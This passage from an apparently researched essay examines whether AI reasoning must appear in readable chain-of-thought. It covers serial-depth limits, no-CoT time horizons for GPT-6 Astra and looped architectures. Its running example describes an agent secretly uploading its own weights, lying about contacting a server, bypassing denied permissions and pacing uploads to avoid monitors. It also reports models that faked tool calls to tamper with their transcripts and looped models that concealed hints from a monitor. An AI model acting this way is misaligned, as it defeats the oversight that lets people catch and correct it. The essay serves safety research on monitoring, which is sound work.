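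Those who expect long deliberation can point out that the agent has never been in this situation. It might upload a small part of the weights today, or first ask for wider permissions. To compare these options, it has to forecast who will review the request, what they will look at, whether earlier uploads will come to light, and how it could respond. Each forecast depends on the one before, and the answers are uncertain, as in the processes that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved P-complete. The agent also has to start again when an administrator changes the rules. If each forecast took five layers, a model with 60 layers could make at most twelve in a row before it had to write something down.

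This seems right for a plan that the agent must work out in advance. But the agent can replace some of the forecasting with trial and error. It can upload a small file, see whether anyone reacts, and then decide what to do next. The chain of steps is still long and still passes through tokens, but these may be ordinary commands and their results, with no reasoning about the monitor. Whether the motive behind them appears anywhere in the text is a separate question.

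A single deceptive choice takes far fewer steps. Suppose a colleague asks the agent why it contacted the outside server. The agent has to recognize that the truth would end its attempt, then think of an innocent reason that fits the logs, such as downloading a software package. That takes two or three steps, and the agent needn't write out a plan before it lies. Models already do something similar when a prompt nudges them toward a wrong answer and they write a justification for it. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that the model must then be considering that answer before it writes the justification.

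One lie would not get the weights onto the server, though. The lie also has to be consistent with whatever the colleague finds out later, which the agent may not have foreseen. Other harms may need only one choice. An agent that reviews code could approve a change with a serious flaw, or find an unprotected password and use it. The 1987 result offers little reassurance about harms like these.

The agent might also have learned a policy that works without much thought. If it did thousands of computer tasks in training and earned rewards whenever it got around a blocked permission, it could have a habit of looking for another account whenever the system denies it access. This habit could take it a long way toward the server without the agent ever working out a plan. The chess networks show that what a model has stored can work in situations it has never seen.

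But Ruoss and colleagues' networks needed billions of training examples, and the rules of chess never changed. An agent might have had plenty of practice getting around permissions, but it could not have practiced avoiding one company's new monitoring system. We should expect an agent that relies on stored habits to be skilled in situations similar to its training and clumsy in others. The danger therefore depends partly on what developers reward, which we can't learn from a network's depth.

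Finally, the agent could make a new plan at every turn and never need a long one. Ruoss and colleagues' chess program works this way. Its input is the current position with almost no history, so it has no record of its earlier plans. It plays very well, but when it has several ways to win, it can fail to stick to one. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it chose a move that led to checkmate in five. On the next turn it might have switched to another winning line. Because it sometimes failed to finish such games, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the program rated its five best moves as almost certain wins.

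A language model has an advantage over this program because it can read its earlier actions. If our agent has uploaded 12 of 40 parts, it can see from the log that part 13 is next, and it needs little thought to decide whether to send that part now. The model can also reuse cached activations, as Gemma does with the rhyme. If the agent continues in a new session from a written summary, it loses these activations and must work out the plan again from the text.

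Replanning works less well when a step is useful only because of a much later one. Suppose the best way to upload the weights without surprising anyone is to spend a month uploading large, harmless files first. An agent without a written plan would have to work out again each day why the harmless uploads are useful. If it can't do this within one forward pass, it will probably stop uploading them or send the weights too early.

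## How much do current models solve without writing anything?

An agent that must work out anew each day why it is uploading harmless files can do so without writing anything down only if the reasoning fits into one forward pass. Researchers can't determine from the theorems or the number of layers how much reasoning a trained model fits into one pass, so they measure it. They make a model answer problems immediately and compare its results with the time people would need to solve them.

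The usual measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before a model that can't write a chain of thought gets it right less than half the time. A model with a five-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that would take a person five minutes, and it answers almost immediately.

### Three and a half minutes of mathematics

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated this horizon on easy mathematics problems. He considers opaque reasoning a key risk factor for scheming, and uses mathematics as a proxy for it. The method comes from the evaluation organization METR, which developed it for long tasks that models do with all their usual abilities. It fits a curve to the results, linking the time $t$ that a task takes a person to the model's chance of success:

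$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

The chance of success is one half at $t = h$, so $h$ is the horizon. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $b = 1$ and a horizon of four minutes, a model would solve 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of sixteen-minute ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt got the human solving times behind this figure from Opus 4.5 itself rather than by timing people. With its reasoning switched on, the model estimated how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Greenblatt found the estimates roughly reasonable. If they were all double the true times, the true horizon would be half as long, but comparisons between models would still hold. If only the estimates for hard problems were too long, those comparisons would be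 distorted too.

Greenblatt also tested questions that chain two or three facts. To name the element whose atomic number is Mozart's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 35 and then that element 35 is bromine. Asking when that element was discovered adds a third step. These chains test serial depth more directly than a mixed set of mathematics problems, because the model needs each fact before it can look up the next.

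*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that repeating the question helps in mathematics, and it also helps on such chains. This is puzzling because a repeated question adds positions but no layers. There are three possible explanations, none of which requires a longer chain of steps. A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggested that the repeats may make the task stand out more, or that the model may run many unreliable attempts in parallel and settle on the most common result. The causal mask may also contribute. If "Mozart" comes near the end of the question, few positions can use the name before the model has to answer, while every position in a second copy can.

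### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, the estimates were several times higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, 31 of which have single-token answers. The researchers instructed Astra to begin its reply with the answer and not to plan or check anything, and Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. They think its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same kind of fit had given 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but with an interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

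They had not expected this so soon. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives AISI's horizon estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had limited time for its tests and warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the training data contained some of the problems, Astra could recall their answers with hardly any computation. On the competition problems in the September post, Astra's horizon lies between 17 and 41 minutes, which agrees well with AISI's estimate. This doesn't rule out contamination, since Astra may have seen those problems in training too.

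In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the Institute's wider findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The evidence comes from tests done before the models' release, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

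The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra silently solved math problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached only about 6 minutes on the same scale. The rise from 30.9 minutes in the September figures to 40 in the December ones doesn't show that Astra improved, because a change in the problems or in the students used for comparison would also move the number. The ratio between Astra and earlier models is more informative. It was about nine in September and seven in December.

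OpenAI saw the same trend in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't move its reasoning into a tool call or a long answer. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers. Even with reasoning on, Astra wrote shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and left them empty or nearly empty more often. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to write out its reasoning.

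### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

The mathematics estimates are fairly consistent, but the horizon across all subjects depends heavily on how one calculates it. The first fit in the September post, to the 31 single-token benchmarks, gave 2.5 hours. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a median of 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the suite.

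The suite has too few long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and few other tasks were long enough to make it fail, but it got many short puzzles wrong. The best-fitting curve is therefore almost flat, so a small change in the data moves its 50% crossing point a long way.

To pin down the curve, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours. They assumed that Astra would get every one of these tasks wrong. The horizon then fell from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The exponent $b$ doubled from 0.276 to 0.554. The two curves imply these success rates:

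| Human time for the task | Original fit | With ten hypothetical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 42% | 14% |
| 96 hours | 27% | 4% |

By the original fit, Astra would instantly solve more than a quarter of the problems that take a person 96 hours. That is very hard to believe, so some correction is reasonable. But the size of the correction is a guess. The researchers chose ten hypothetical benchmarks to balance the ten that Astra had nearly solved, and other choices give quite different horizons:

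| Hypothetical benchmarks added | Median horizon |
|---|---|
| one, with 32-hour tasks | 1.6 hours |
| three, with tasks from 4 hours up | 43 minutes |
| ten, with tasks from 2 hours up | 21 minutes |
| twenty, with tasks from 1 hour up | 13 minutes |

A commenter asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data predicted something else. One of the researchers replied that a fitted curve is weak evidence when a model has solved so many of the tasks, and that Astra already does badly on much shorter puzzles, so it would be odd if it could do day-long versions of them. This is a good reason to expect zeros on some long tasks, but it doesn't determine how many such tasks to add. The researcher conceded that the bounds were not very principled, and the post calls for new benchmarks with longer tasks.

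Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. A separate horizon can be computed for only 16 of the 37 benchmarks, and the median of these is two to three minutes, no better than the overall figure for GPT-5.5. The post's appendix recommends this median for the comparison, but the 16 benchmarks exclude several on which Astra improved most, so the median misses much of the progress.

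The length of task that Astra gets right 80% of the time is much more stable, at one minute in the original fit and 1.5 minutes with the hypothetical benchmarks. It changes little because the suite has plenty of real tasks of about that length. An agent whose plan fails after a single wrong judgment would have to rely on something like this shorter horizon, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has to guard against an occasional lucky success on a longer task.

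### Perfect lookups and failed puzzles

The separate benchmark scores are more informative than any average. All the numbers below are for immediate answers and include lucky guesses. The last column gives the 95% interval for Astra's horizon on each benchmark alone, where there is a meaningful one.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% | none, all solved |
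| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | none, nearly all solved |
| chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| crosswords | 14% | 24% | 23 to 34 seconds |
| hash | 4% | 20% | 1.3 to 1.8 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 7 to 25 seconds |

GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times, while Astra answered each once, with a different prompt. According to the post, this makes little difference. A change of prompt seems unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 92%.

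Ten lookups in a row is impressive given that most of the open models Jin and colleagues tested lost track after two or three pointers, though the tests differ. Ten lookups are still well within the depth limit, since they take ten layers at one lookup per layer, or only four rounds with the doubling method. The benchmark stops at ten, so it doesn't show where Astra would start to fail.

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A person usually tries one rule after another. A wide network could test many rules at once, then use the right one to compute many cells of the new grid in parallel. These puzzles may therefore take a person several minutes without requiring a long chain of dependent steps.

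Sudoku and KenKen suit this approach less well. In a KenKen, no digit may repeat in a row or column, and the digits in each outlined group of cells must combine to give a stated number by addition, multiplication or another operation. Filling in one cell often settles the next, which settles another, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed for a while. Astra scored low on both puzzles, as we would expect if it ran out of layers partway through.

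However, Astra also does badly on crosswords, which mostly test knowledge and wordplay. It does well on chess puzzles, which require looking several moves ahead, perhaps because it has learned to recognize good moves, as the chess networks did. KenKens are rarer, so Astra may have had less practice with them. Without tests that vary only the number of steps, we can't say how much of Astra's failure on these puzzles is due to depth and how much to training.

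The suite also contains questions about strategic scheming, which come closest to the planning that worries safety researchers. Astra correctly answered 92% of those with a numerical answer and GPT-5.5 answered 68%, but there were so few of these questions that Astra's horizon on them could be anywhere from 9 minutes to more than 8 hours. On the open-ended questions, Astra scored 85% and GPT-5.5 scored 36%, though a model can work some things out while writing a longer answer.

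### Silent reasoning and pretraining

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, traced no-CoT performance largely to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that it improves as the perplexity of the base model, the model after pretraining alone, goes down. If $p_t$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, its perplexity on a text of $T$ tokens is

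$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Bigr).$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The link makes sense because pretraining rewards a model for answering without writing out steps. When a textbook prints an equals sign and then a result, the model has to predict the result in a single forward pass, either by remembering it or by working it out. Better prediction therefore comes partly from fitting more computation into each pass, though perplexity doesn't separate that from knowing more facts. Hu and colleagues found that training on long written reasoning left the effective depth of Qwen models unchanged, which fits this explanation.

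Some changes to the architecture also improved no-CoT performance, so pretraining is not the only cause. But if pretraining is a major cause, developers can't easily keep silent reasoning weak, because better prediction also makes models more useful in general. Wang, Low and colleagues call no-CoT performance an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect traces to become less reliable for monitoring as models improve.

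### Why minutes are not steps

The time a human needs for a task mostly reflects its total work, while the depth limit concerns only its serial steps. A horizon of 30 minutes therefore does not imply half an hour of hidden deliberation.

If each step takes a person one minute, adding up 30 receipts and doing 30 successive squarings modulo a fixed number both count as 30-minute tasks. But a wide enough network can add up all the receipts at once, while it has to do the squarings in order unless it finds a shortcut.

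The contrast is even starker for Astra, whose horizon is about 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions but about 15 seconds for KenKens, roughly 600 times shorter. A person needs a lot of time to read a long record line by line, while a transformer processes the whole record in parallel. A KenKen has only a few cells to read, and a person spends nearly all of their time on deductions.

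Stored knowledge also makes the minutes misleading. Knowing the right theorem may let a student solve a problem in two minutes instead of spending half an hour finding a way to do without it, and Astra was trained on far more mathematics than a student has read. The horizon also depends on whom we compare the model with, since the same problem takes the median AIME participant longer than a top competitor.

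The growth of the horizon is hard to explain by depth alone. By AISI's September figures, it rose by a factor of 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, reaching 31 minutes. Sheffield and colleagues guess that Astra is at most about three times as deep as the models just before it. If each human minute corresponded to a fixed number of serial steps, tripling the depth should raise the horizon to only about 11 minutes. Astra may do more in parallel and from memory, earlier models may have left much of their depth unused, or both. The experiments on effective depth make the second explanation plausible.

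A model whose horizon is 15 seconds on one task and hours on another has no single amount of planning time. How far it can scheme silently depends on how much of the scheming can be done in parallel or from memory. Two commenters debating monitoring, however, treated the horizon as time to plan in. One argued on the September post that, if these horizons apply to planning at all, even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of a harmless-looking way to start. An agent could also repeat such a thought at every turn. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided that Astra hadn't held back in the tests.

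Astra's scores are consistent with the limit on serial depth, but none of them tests it closely. A better test would use a chain of identical steps with no known shortcut, each easy enough for the model to do reliably on its own, and lengthen the chain until the model fails. Researchers could then check whether more training lets the model handle longer chains, or whether only more layers do. If only more layers helped, that would directly support the necessity claim in a frontier model. The closest test so far is Astra's ten lookups, on which it has made no errors.

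## What changes when a model loops or passes on its hidden state?

A developer can give a model more serial steps that it doesn't write down, without adding layers. The model can run the same layers several times before it writes a token, or it can send a hidden vector back to the first layer along with the token. The claim that a model must write down its hard reasoning depends on the standard transformer design, in which only tokens carry results from the upper layers back to the first one.

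Sheffield and colleagues work out how such changes affect opaque serial depth. Let $D$ be the depth of one ordinary forward pass. A model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth of $D$ however much it writes, even if it summarizes its text to save space, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other agents.

### Recurrent layers

Some models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a hidden state $s$ and updates it at every position, so information moves along the text without moving up the network:

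$$s_{t-1}^{\ell} \to s_t^{\ell}$$

A single layer could then contain a chain of steps as long as the text. In Mamba, a well-known design of this type, the chain has a shortcut. If we simplify the state to a single number, each update has the form

$$s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t,$$

and two updates in a row make another update of the same form:

$$s_t = a_t a_{t-1}\, s_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t).$$

Mamba computes $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the layer's input, not from the state, so the values for all positions can be computed in parallel. A circuit can then combine the updates in pairs, as with permutations. Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when software runs it one position at a time.

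DeltaNets are similar, but their updates multiply the state by a matrix, so each round of combining takes several steps, because multiplying matrices involves adding up long lists of numbers. Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model with DeltaNet layers, has much more depth per layer than a standard transformer. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning.

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, as in $s_t = \tanh(W s_{t-1} + x_t)$. Nobody knows a general way to combine such steps, so the depth of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

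### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends the vector from its last layer back to its first layer at the same position, and writes a token only after the final loop. With $k$ loops, its depth is $kD$. Many designs loop only some of the layers. The effective number of layers is then

$$L_{\text{fixed}} + k\,L_{\text{loop}}.$$

Ouro-2.6B, a small open model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 effective layers. The AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests that larger models loop less. Huginn, an experimental model with 3.5 billion weights, trained with 32 loops on average and could use 64. Loopie, with 20 billion weights, uses two. For the same amount of computation, adding weights has usually helped more than adding loops.

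In theory, loops add a great deal if their number grows with the length $n$ of the text. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that, for $d \ge 1$,

$$\text{polynomial padding} + O(\log^d n)\ \text{loops} = \mathsf{TC}^d.$$

TC$^d$ is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$. TC$^1$ contains NC1, so about $\log n$ loops are enough for the five-object problem. They are also enough to decide whether a path joins two points in a network. The theorem uses the same idealized attention and normalization as the result about padding alone.

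The proof works by translating problems into one another. With padding, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do anything in TC$^0$, including simple translations. With $\log n$ loops, it can also solve the path problem. Every problem solvable with logarithmic memory translates into the path problem, so the transformer can carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory. Such a translation can turn any problem in TC$^d$ into the question of what a given circuit outputs, which the transformer can answer with a number of loops proportional to the circuit's depth.

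Together, the classes TC$^d$ make up NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions. Unless NC and P are equal, P-complete problems lie outside NC, so written reasoning of polynomial length is still more powerful than this kind of looping. For a text of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square is about 400, while Ouro uses four loops at any length. A model with a fixed number of loops is a deeper transformer with repeated weights, so it stays in TC$^0$.

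### When loops share cached activations

Every loop produces its own keys and values, so four loops need four times as much cache as one. Sheffield and colleagues note that the Huginn paper also proposes a version in which different depths share cache entries. This saves memory, but the depth then grows with the number of tokens.

Suppose that all $k$ loops use the same entries and each loop overwrites what the last one stored. When the model begins a new token, its first loop reads what the final loop left behind at the token before:

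$$\text{loop } k,\ \text{token } t-1 \;\to\; \text{loop } 1,\ \text{token } t$$

The new token then passes through its own $k$ loops and leaves its results for the next token. Getting from a layer in the first loop to the same layer in the last one takes $k-1$ full loops, so every additional token lengthens the chain by that much. For $T$ tokens, the depth is about

$$\bigl[k + (T-1)(k-1)\bigr]\,D.$$

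With one loop, this is $D$. With four loops and 1,000 tokens, it is about 3,000 times $D$, even if all the tokens are dots. To bound a model's depth, we therefore need to know which cached activations each loop can read, as well as how many loops the model uses per token.

### Sending the hidden vector along

Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta, skips the tokens during part of its reasoning. It feeds the vector from the top layer directly into the first layer at the next position:

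$$h_i^{L} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

After $s$ such latent steps, the depth is $sD$, and nothing has appeared in the text.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still writes ordinary tokens. At each step, it combines the new token's embedding with the top-layer vector from the previous step, which a standard transformer discards after choosing the token. The vector supplies the content, and the embedding only scales it. This takes two extra matrix multiplications, less than 1% of the computation in a forward pass. The model can then carry out a hidden chain of computation of depth $TD$ while writing $T$ tokens that look like a normal trace.

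Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model has less need to put intermediate results into words. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning trace would see this as the main drawback.

Training is harder with this kind of feedback, because the hardware can't simply process all positions at once. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) designed a way to train a similar model without going through the text one position at a time. Their method starts with a single forward pass over the whole text.

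*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes even more information from one position to the next. Each layer can read the previous position's results from the same layer and those above it, and the final vector still goes back into the input. The serial depth again grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Two loops, twice the layers or 1,000 latent steps

The model in the earlier example has 60 layers of about 0.8 billion weights each, and one forward pass has a depth of 5,160.

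| Design | Weights in the layers | Depth | Pointers followed at one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 48 billion | 5,160 | 60 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 48 billion | 10,320 | 120 |
| 120 layers, run once | 97 billion | 10,320 | 120 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 latent steps | 48 billion | 5,160,000 | 60,000 |

A 120-layer model can do anything that a 60-layer model run twice can, since it could store the same 60 layers twice. So we have no reason to worry more about the looped model based on depth alone. But its developer may be able to add loops after training, while a model with added layers has to be trained again.

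Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard models doubles every three to four years, so running the layers twice adds as much depth as three to four years of progress. At that rate, standard models would take about 34 years to reach the depth of the model with 1,000 latent steps. With just four latent steps, this model would already exceed a depth of 17,000, which no open model that reasons in text exceeds.

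### Hidden memories and revised drafts

A model could also store activations at the end of one task and read them at the start of another. A chain of $m$ such tasks has a depth of $mD$, far less than in a model that passes hidden vectors along with every token, but the stored activations could preserve a plan. An agent that spends a month uploading harmless files before it sends its weights would no longer have to work out each day why it is doing so. If its memory were written notes, it would have to write down the reason, or at least a reminder of it.

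Other designs change the model's weights while it works on a task. Sheffield and colleagues count this as added depth, because weights can carry results from the last layer back to the first, but they are less sure about this case and think a reasonable definition could make exceptions. Ordinary training between tasks doesn't count, since it is not part of the model's reasoning.

Text diffusion models start with a draft that is mostly noise or blanks and revise all of it over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. In LLaDA and Dream, each step reads and produces only tokens, so the depth stays at $D$ under Sheffield and colleagues' rule. The researchers still expect such drafts to be harder to follow than an ordinary trace, because the model works on the whole text at once.

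Google's DiffusionGemma also passes hidden vectors from each step to the next, so $s$ steps have a depth of about $sD$. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often understand what these vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but doubt that it can fully replace a readable trace, and expect it to become less effective as models grow.

### What we know about GPT-6 Astra

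In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. The report relied on an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

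Within hours, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra loops. When the publication Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his statement. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

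| Claim about Astra | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | reported | an anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep traces legible | reported | The Information; Kahn, paraphrasing OpenAI researchers |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | confirmed by OpenAI | Pachocki's statement; GPT-4's depth is not public |
| It has three or four loops | inferred | a guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |
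| It is two or three times as deep as the models just before it | inferred | a possibility that Sheffield and colleagues raise |
| Its loops share cached activations | unknown | unlikely if Pachocki's figure covers a whole text and not just one token |

Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, names these reasons:

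- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The point about pretraining agrees with OpenAI's study of no-CoT performance, which also found that some architectural changes help. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decline in Astra's monitorability.

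*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers double the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long, and a depth 2.3 times as great would account for the whole jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in AISI's September figures. But the estimate comes from comparing different models, and those with more layers usually have more weights and training too. Looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Depth could still explain much of the jump, but OpenAI would have to publish experiments with and without the loops to settle the question.

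### A dial that OpenAI could turn up

Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had said that the news, if true, might be the worst development yet for AI safety. He welcomed Pachocki's figure but pointed out that Astra could have a "dial", now at a low setting, that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little more training. He also asked whether Astra's silent reasoning was above the trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more loops to later models.

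Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, shared the concern that OpenAI had started a race toward ever more recurrent models. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative and tampered with their transcripts by faking tool calls. Greenblatt argues that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have used fake calls to build an elaborate false account of events without revealing this in their traces. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that twice the depth of GPT-4 would not be enough for this, but 10 or 20 times might be. This is a guess, but it shows why the maximum number of loops matters more than the current number.

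Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth is acceptable. Fabien Roger once proposed a limit of 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By his count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so the limit would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving objects that, according to circuit complexity experts he has consulted, a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. The permutation constructions support his objection, since going from 36 layers to 85 raises the longest list they can handle from 128 permutations to a million.

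Pachocki's explanation could also support a more pessimistic conclusion. If traces become less reliable even in shallow networks, limiting the loops won't keep them reliable, and chain of thought was always too fragile to be a main safeguard. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki and Shlegeris, called chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect and fragile but promising enough to develop further.

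The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to their view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' traces were one of the few ways investigators could learn what had happened. Even if several things are weakening the traces, a developer can reject a deeper architecture much more easily than it can give up better pretraining.

### More loops in the same model

Outsiders can change the number of loops in Ouro but not in Astra. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two Ouro reasoning models with the default four loops, then with six and eight. The weights stayed the same, so any difference came from the number of loops.

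In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that the model should take into account. A second language model read the trace and judged whether the first model openly relied on this information. In the stress tests, the prompt also included either an instruction not to mention the information or a warning that a monitor would flag any mention of it.

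A model might have solved some questions without the guess, so the monitor should not have to flag every correct answer. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with the guess and $p_0$ the rate without it. At least a share $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the successes must be due to the guess. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the successes, the monitorability score is

$$\min\left(\frac{f}{R},\ 1\right).$$

For example, if the guess raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, then $R$ is one half. If the monitor flags 30% of the successes, the score is 60%.

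When the prompt told the smaller model to conceal the guess, its scores fell on three tasks:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores also tended to fall on these tasks when the prompt mentioned a monitor, but they stayed fairly stable on the other five. Neither shorter traces nor lower accuracy explained the declines.

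In one logic puzzle, the model had to assign five chapters of a philosophy book to five students. With four loops, its trace referred to the user's guess in 22 passages and raised the question of how to reach the answer without relying on it. With six loops, the trace had six such passages, and the model treated the guess as a check on its work. With eight loops, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

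These tasks measure the models' tendency to write down what they could leave out. They do not test the necessity claim, because copying an answer from the prompt takes so few serial steps that a model with four loops could also do it silently. The models normally use four loops, so their behavior at eight may partly be a reaction to an unusual setting. A model trained with eight loops from the start might behave differently.

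The study also partly answers Greenblatt's question about the dial. Running Ouro with eight loops required no retraining but helped little. With the instruction to conceal the guess, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.2% for the smaller model and from 76.1% to 77.0% for the larger one. Huginn could make good use of 64 loops, but its training had occasionally included that many.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without a stress test, its average score was 81%, compared with 67% to 77% for the ordinary models. The models differ in their training and abilities, so this doesn't show that looping helps. But it is evidence against looped models always being harder to monitor. We would also expect this result if two loops are just another way to get 44 layers.

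### What developers could disclose

Much of the dispute about Astra concerns facts that OpenAI could publish. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of every model they have that is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, partly because a design is easier to abandon before a company builds a product on it.

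A company would not have to reveal its designs. Outside evaluators could check its figures by interviewing employees, who would have a way to report false claims to the evaluators. The company could give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, instead of comparing it with GPT-4's as Pachocki did.

Measuring depth alone would miss some changes. For example, agents that exchanged parts of their cached activations could communicate a lot in hidden form while adding only a little depth. Redwood Research therefore also wants companies to disclose whether agents communicate or store memories this way. Companies could also report whether a new design improves performance without chain of thought more than its overall progress would suggest.

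The proposal also calls for regular stress tests, in which a company trains a model to carry out a task without revealing it in the trace. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own tests. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Sheffield and colleagues would also like companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a deeper one. Such training might give a shallow model skills it would not have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its trace.

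According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must already send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of outside evaluators. It goes to a regulator, whereas Redwood Research wants the main figures to be public.

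To address Greenblatt's concern, a company would have to report more than the depth it currently uses. Sheffield and colleagues consider the highest depth in use the most important figure, but they also suggest reporting the highest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. For a looped model, that would show how far the developer could increase the number of loops.

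## If the steps must be written, do they show what the model is doing and why?

A limit on serial depth forces a model to write down intermediate results of a long computation, but it doesn't determine the language it writes them in. The model also doesn't have to record how it got each result or what the result is for. The argument that the reasoning must be readable because it must be written down therefore depends on its fourth premise, that people can read the reasoning in the tokens it passes through.

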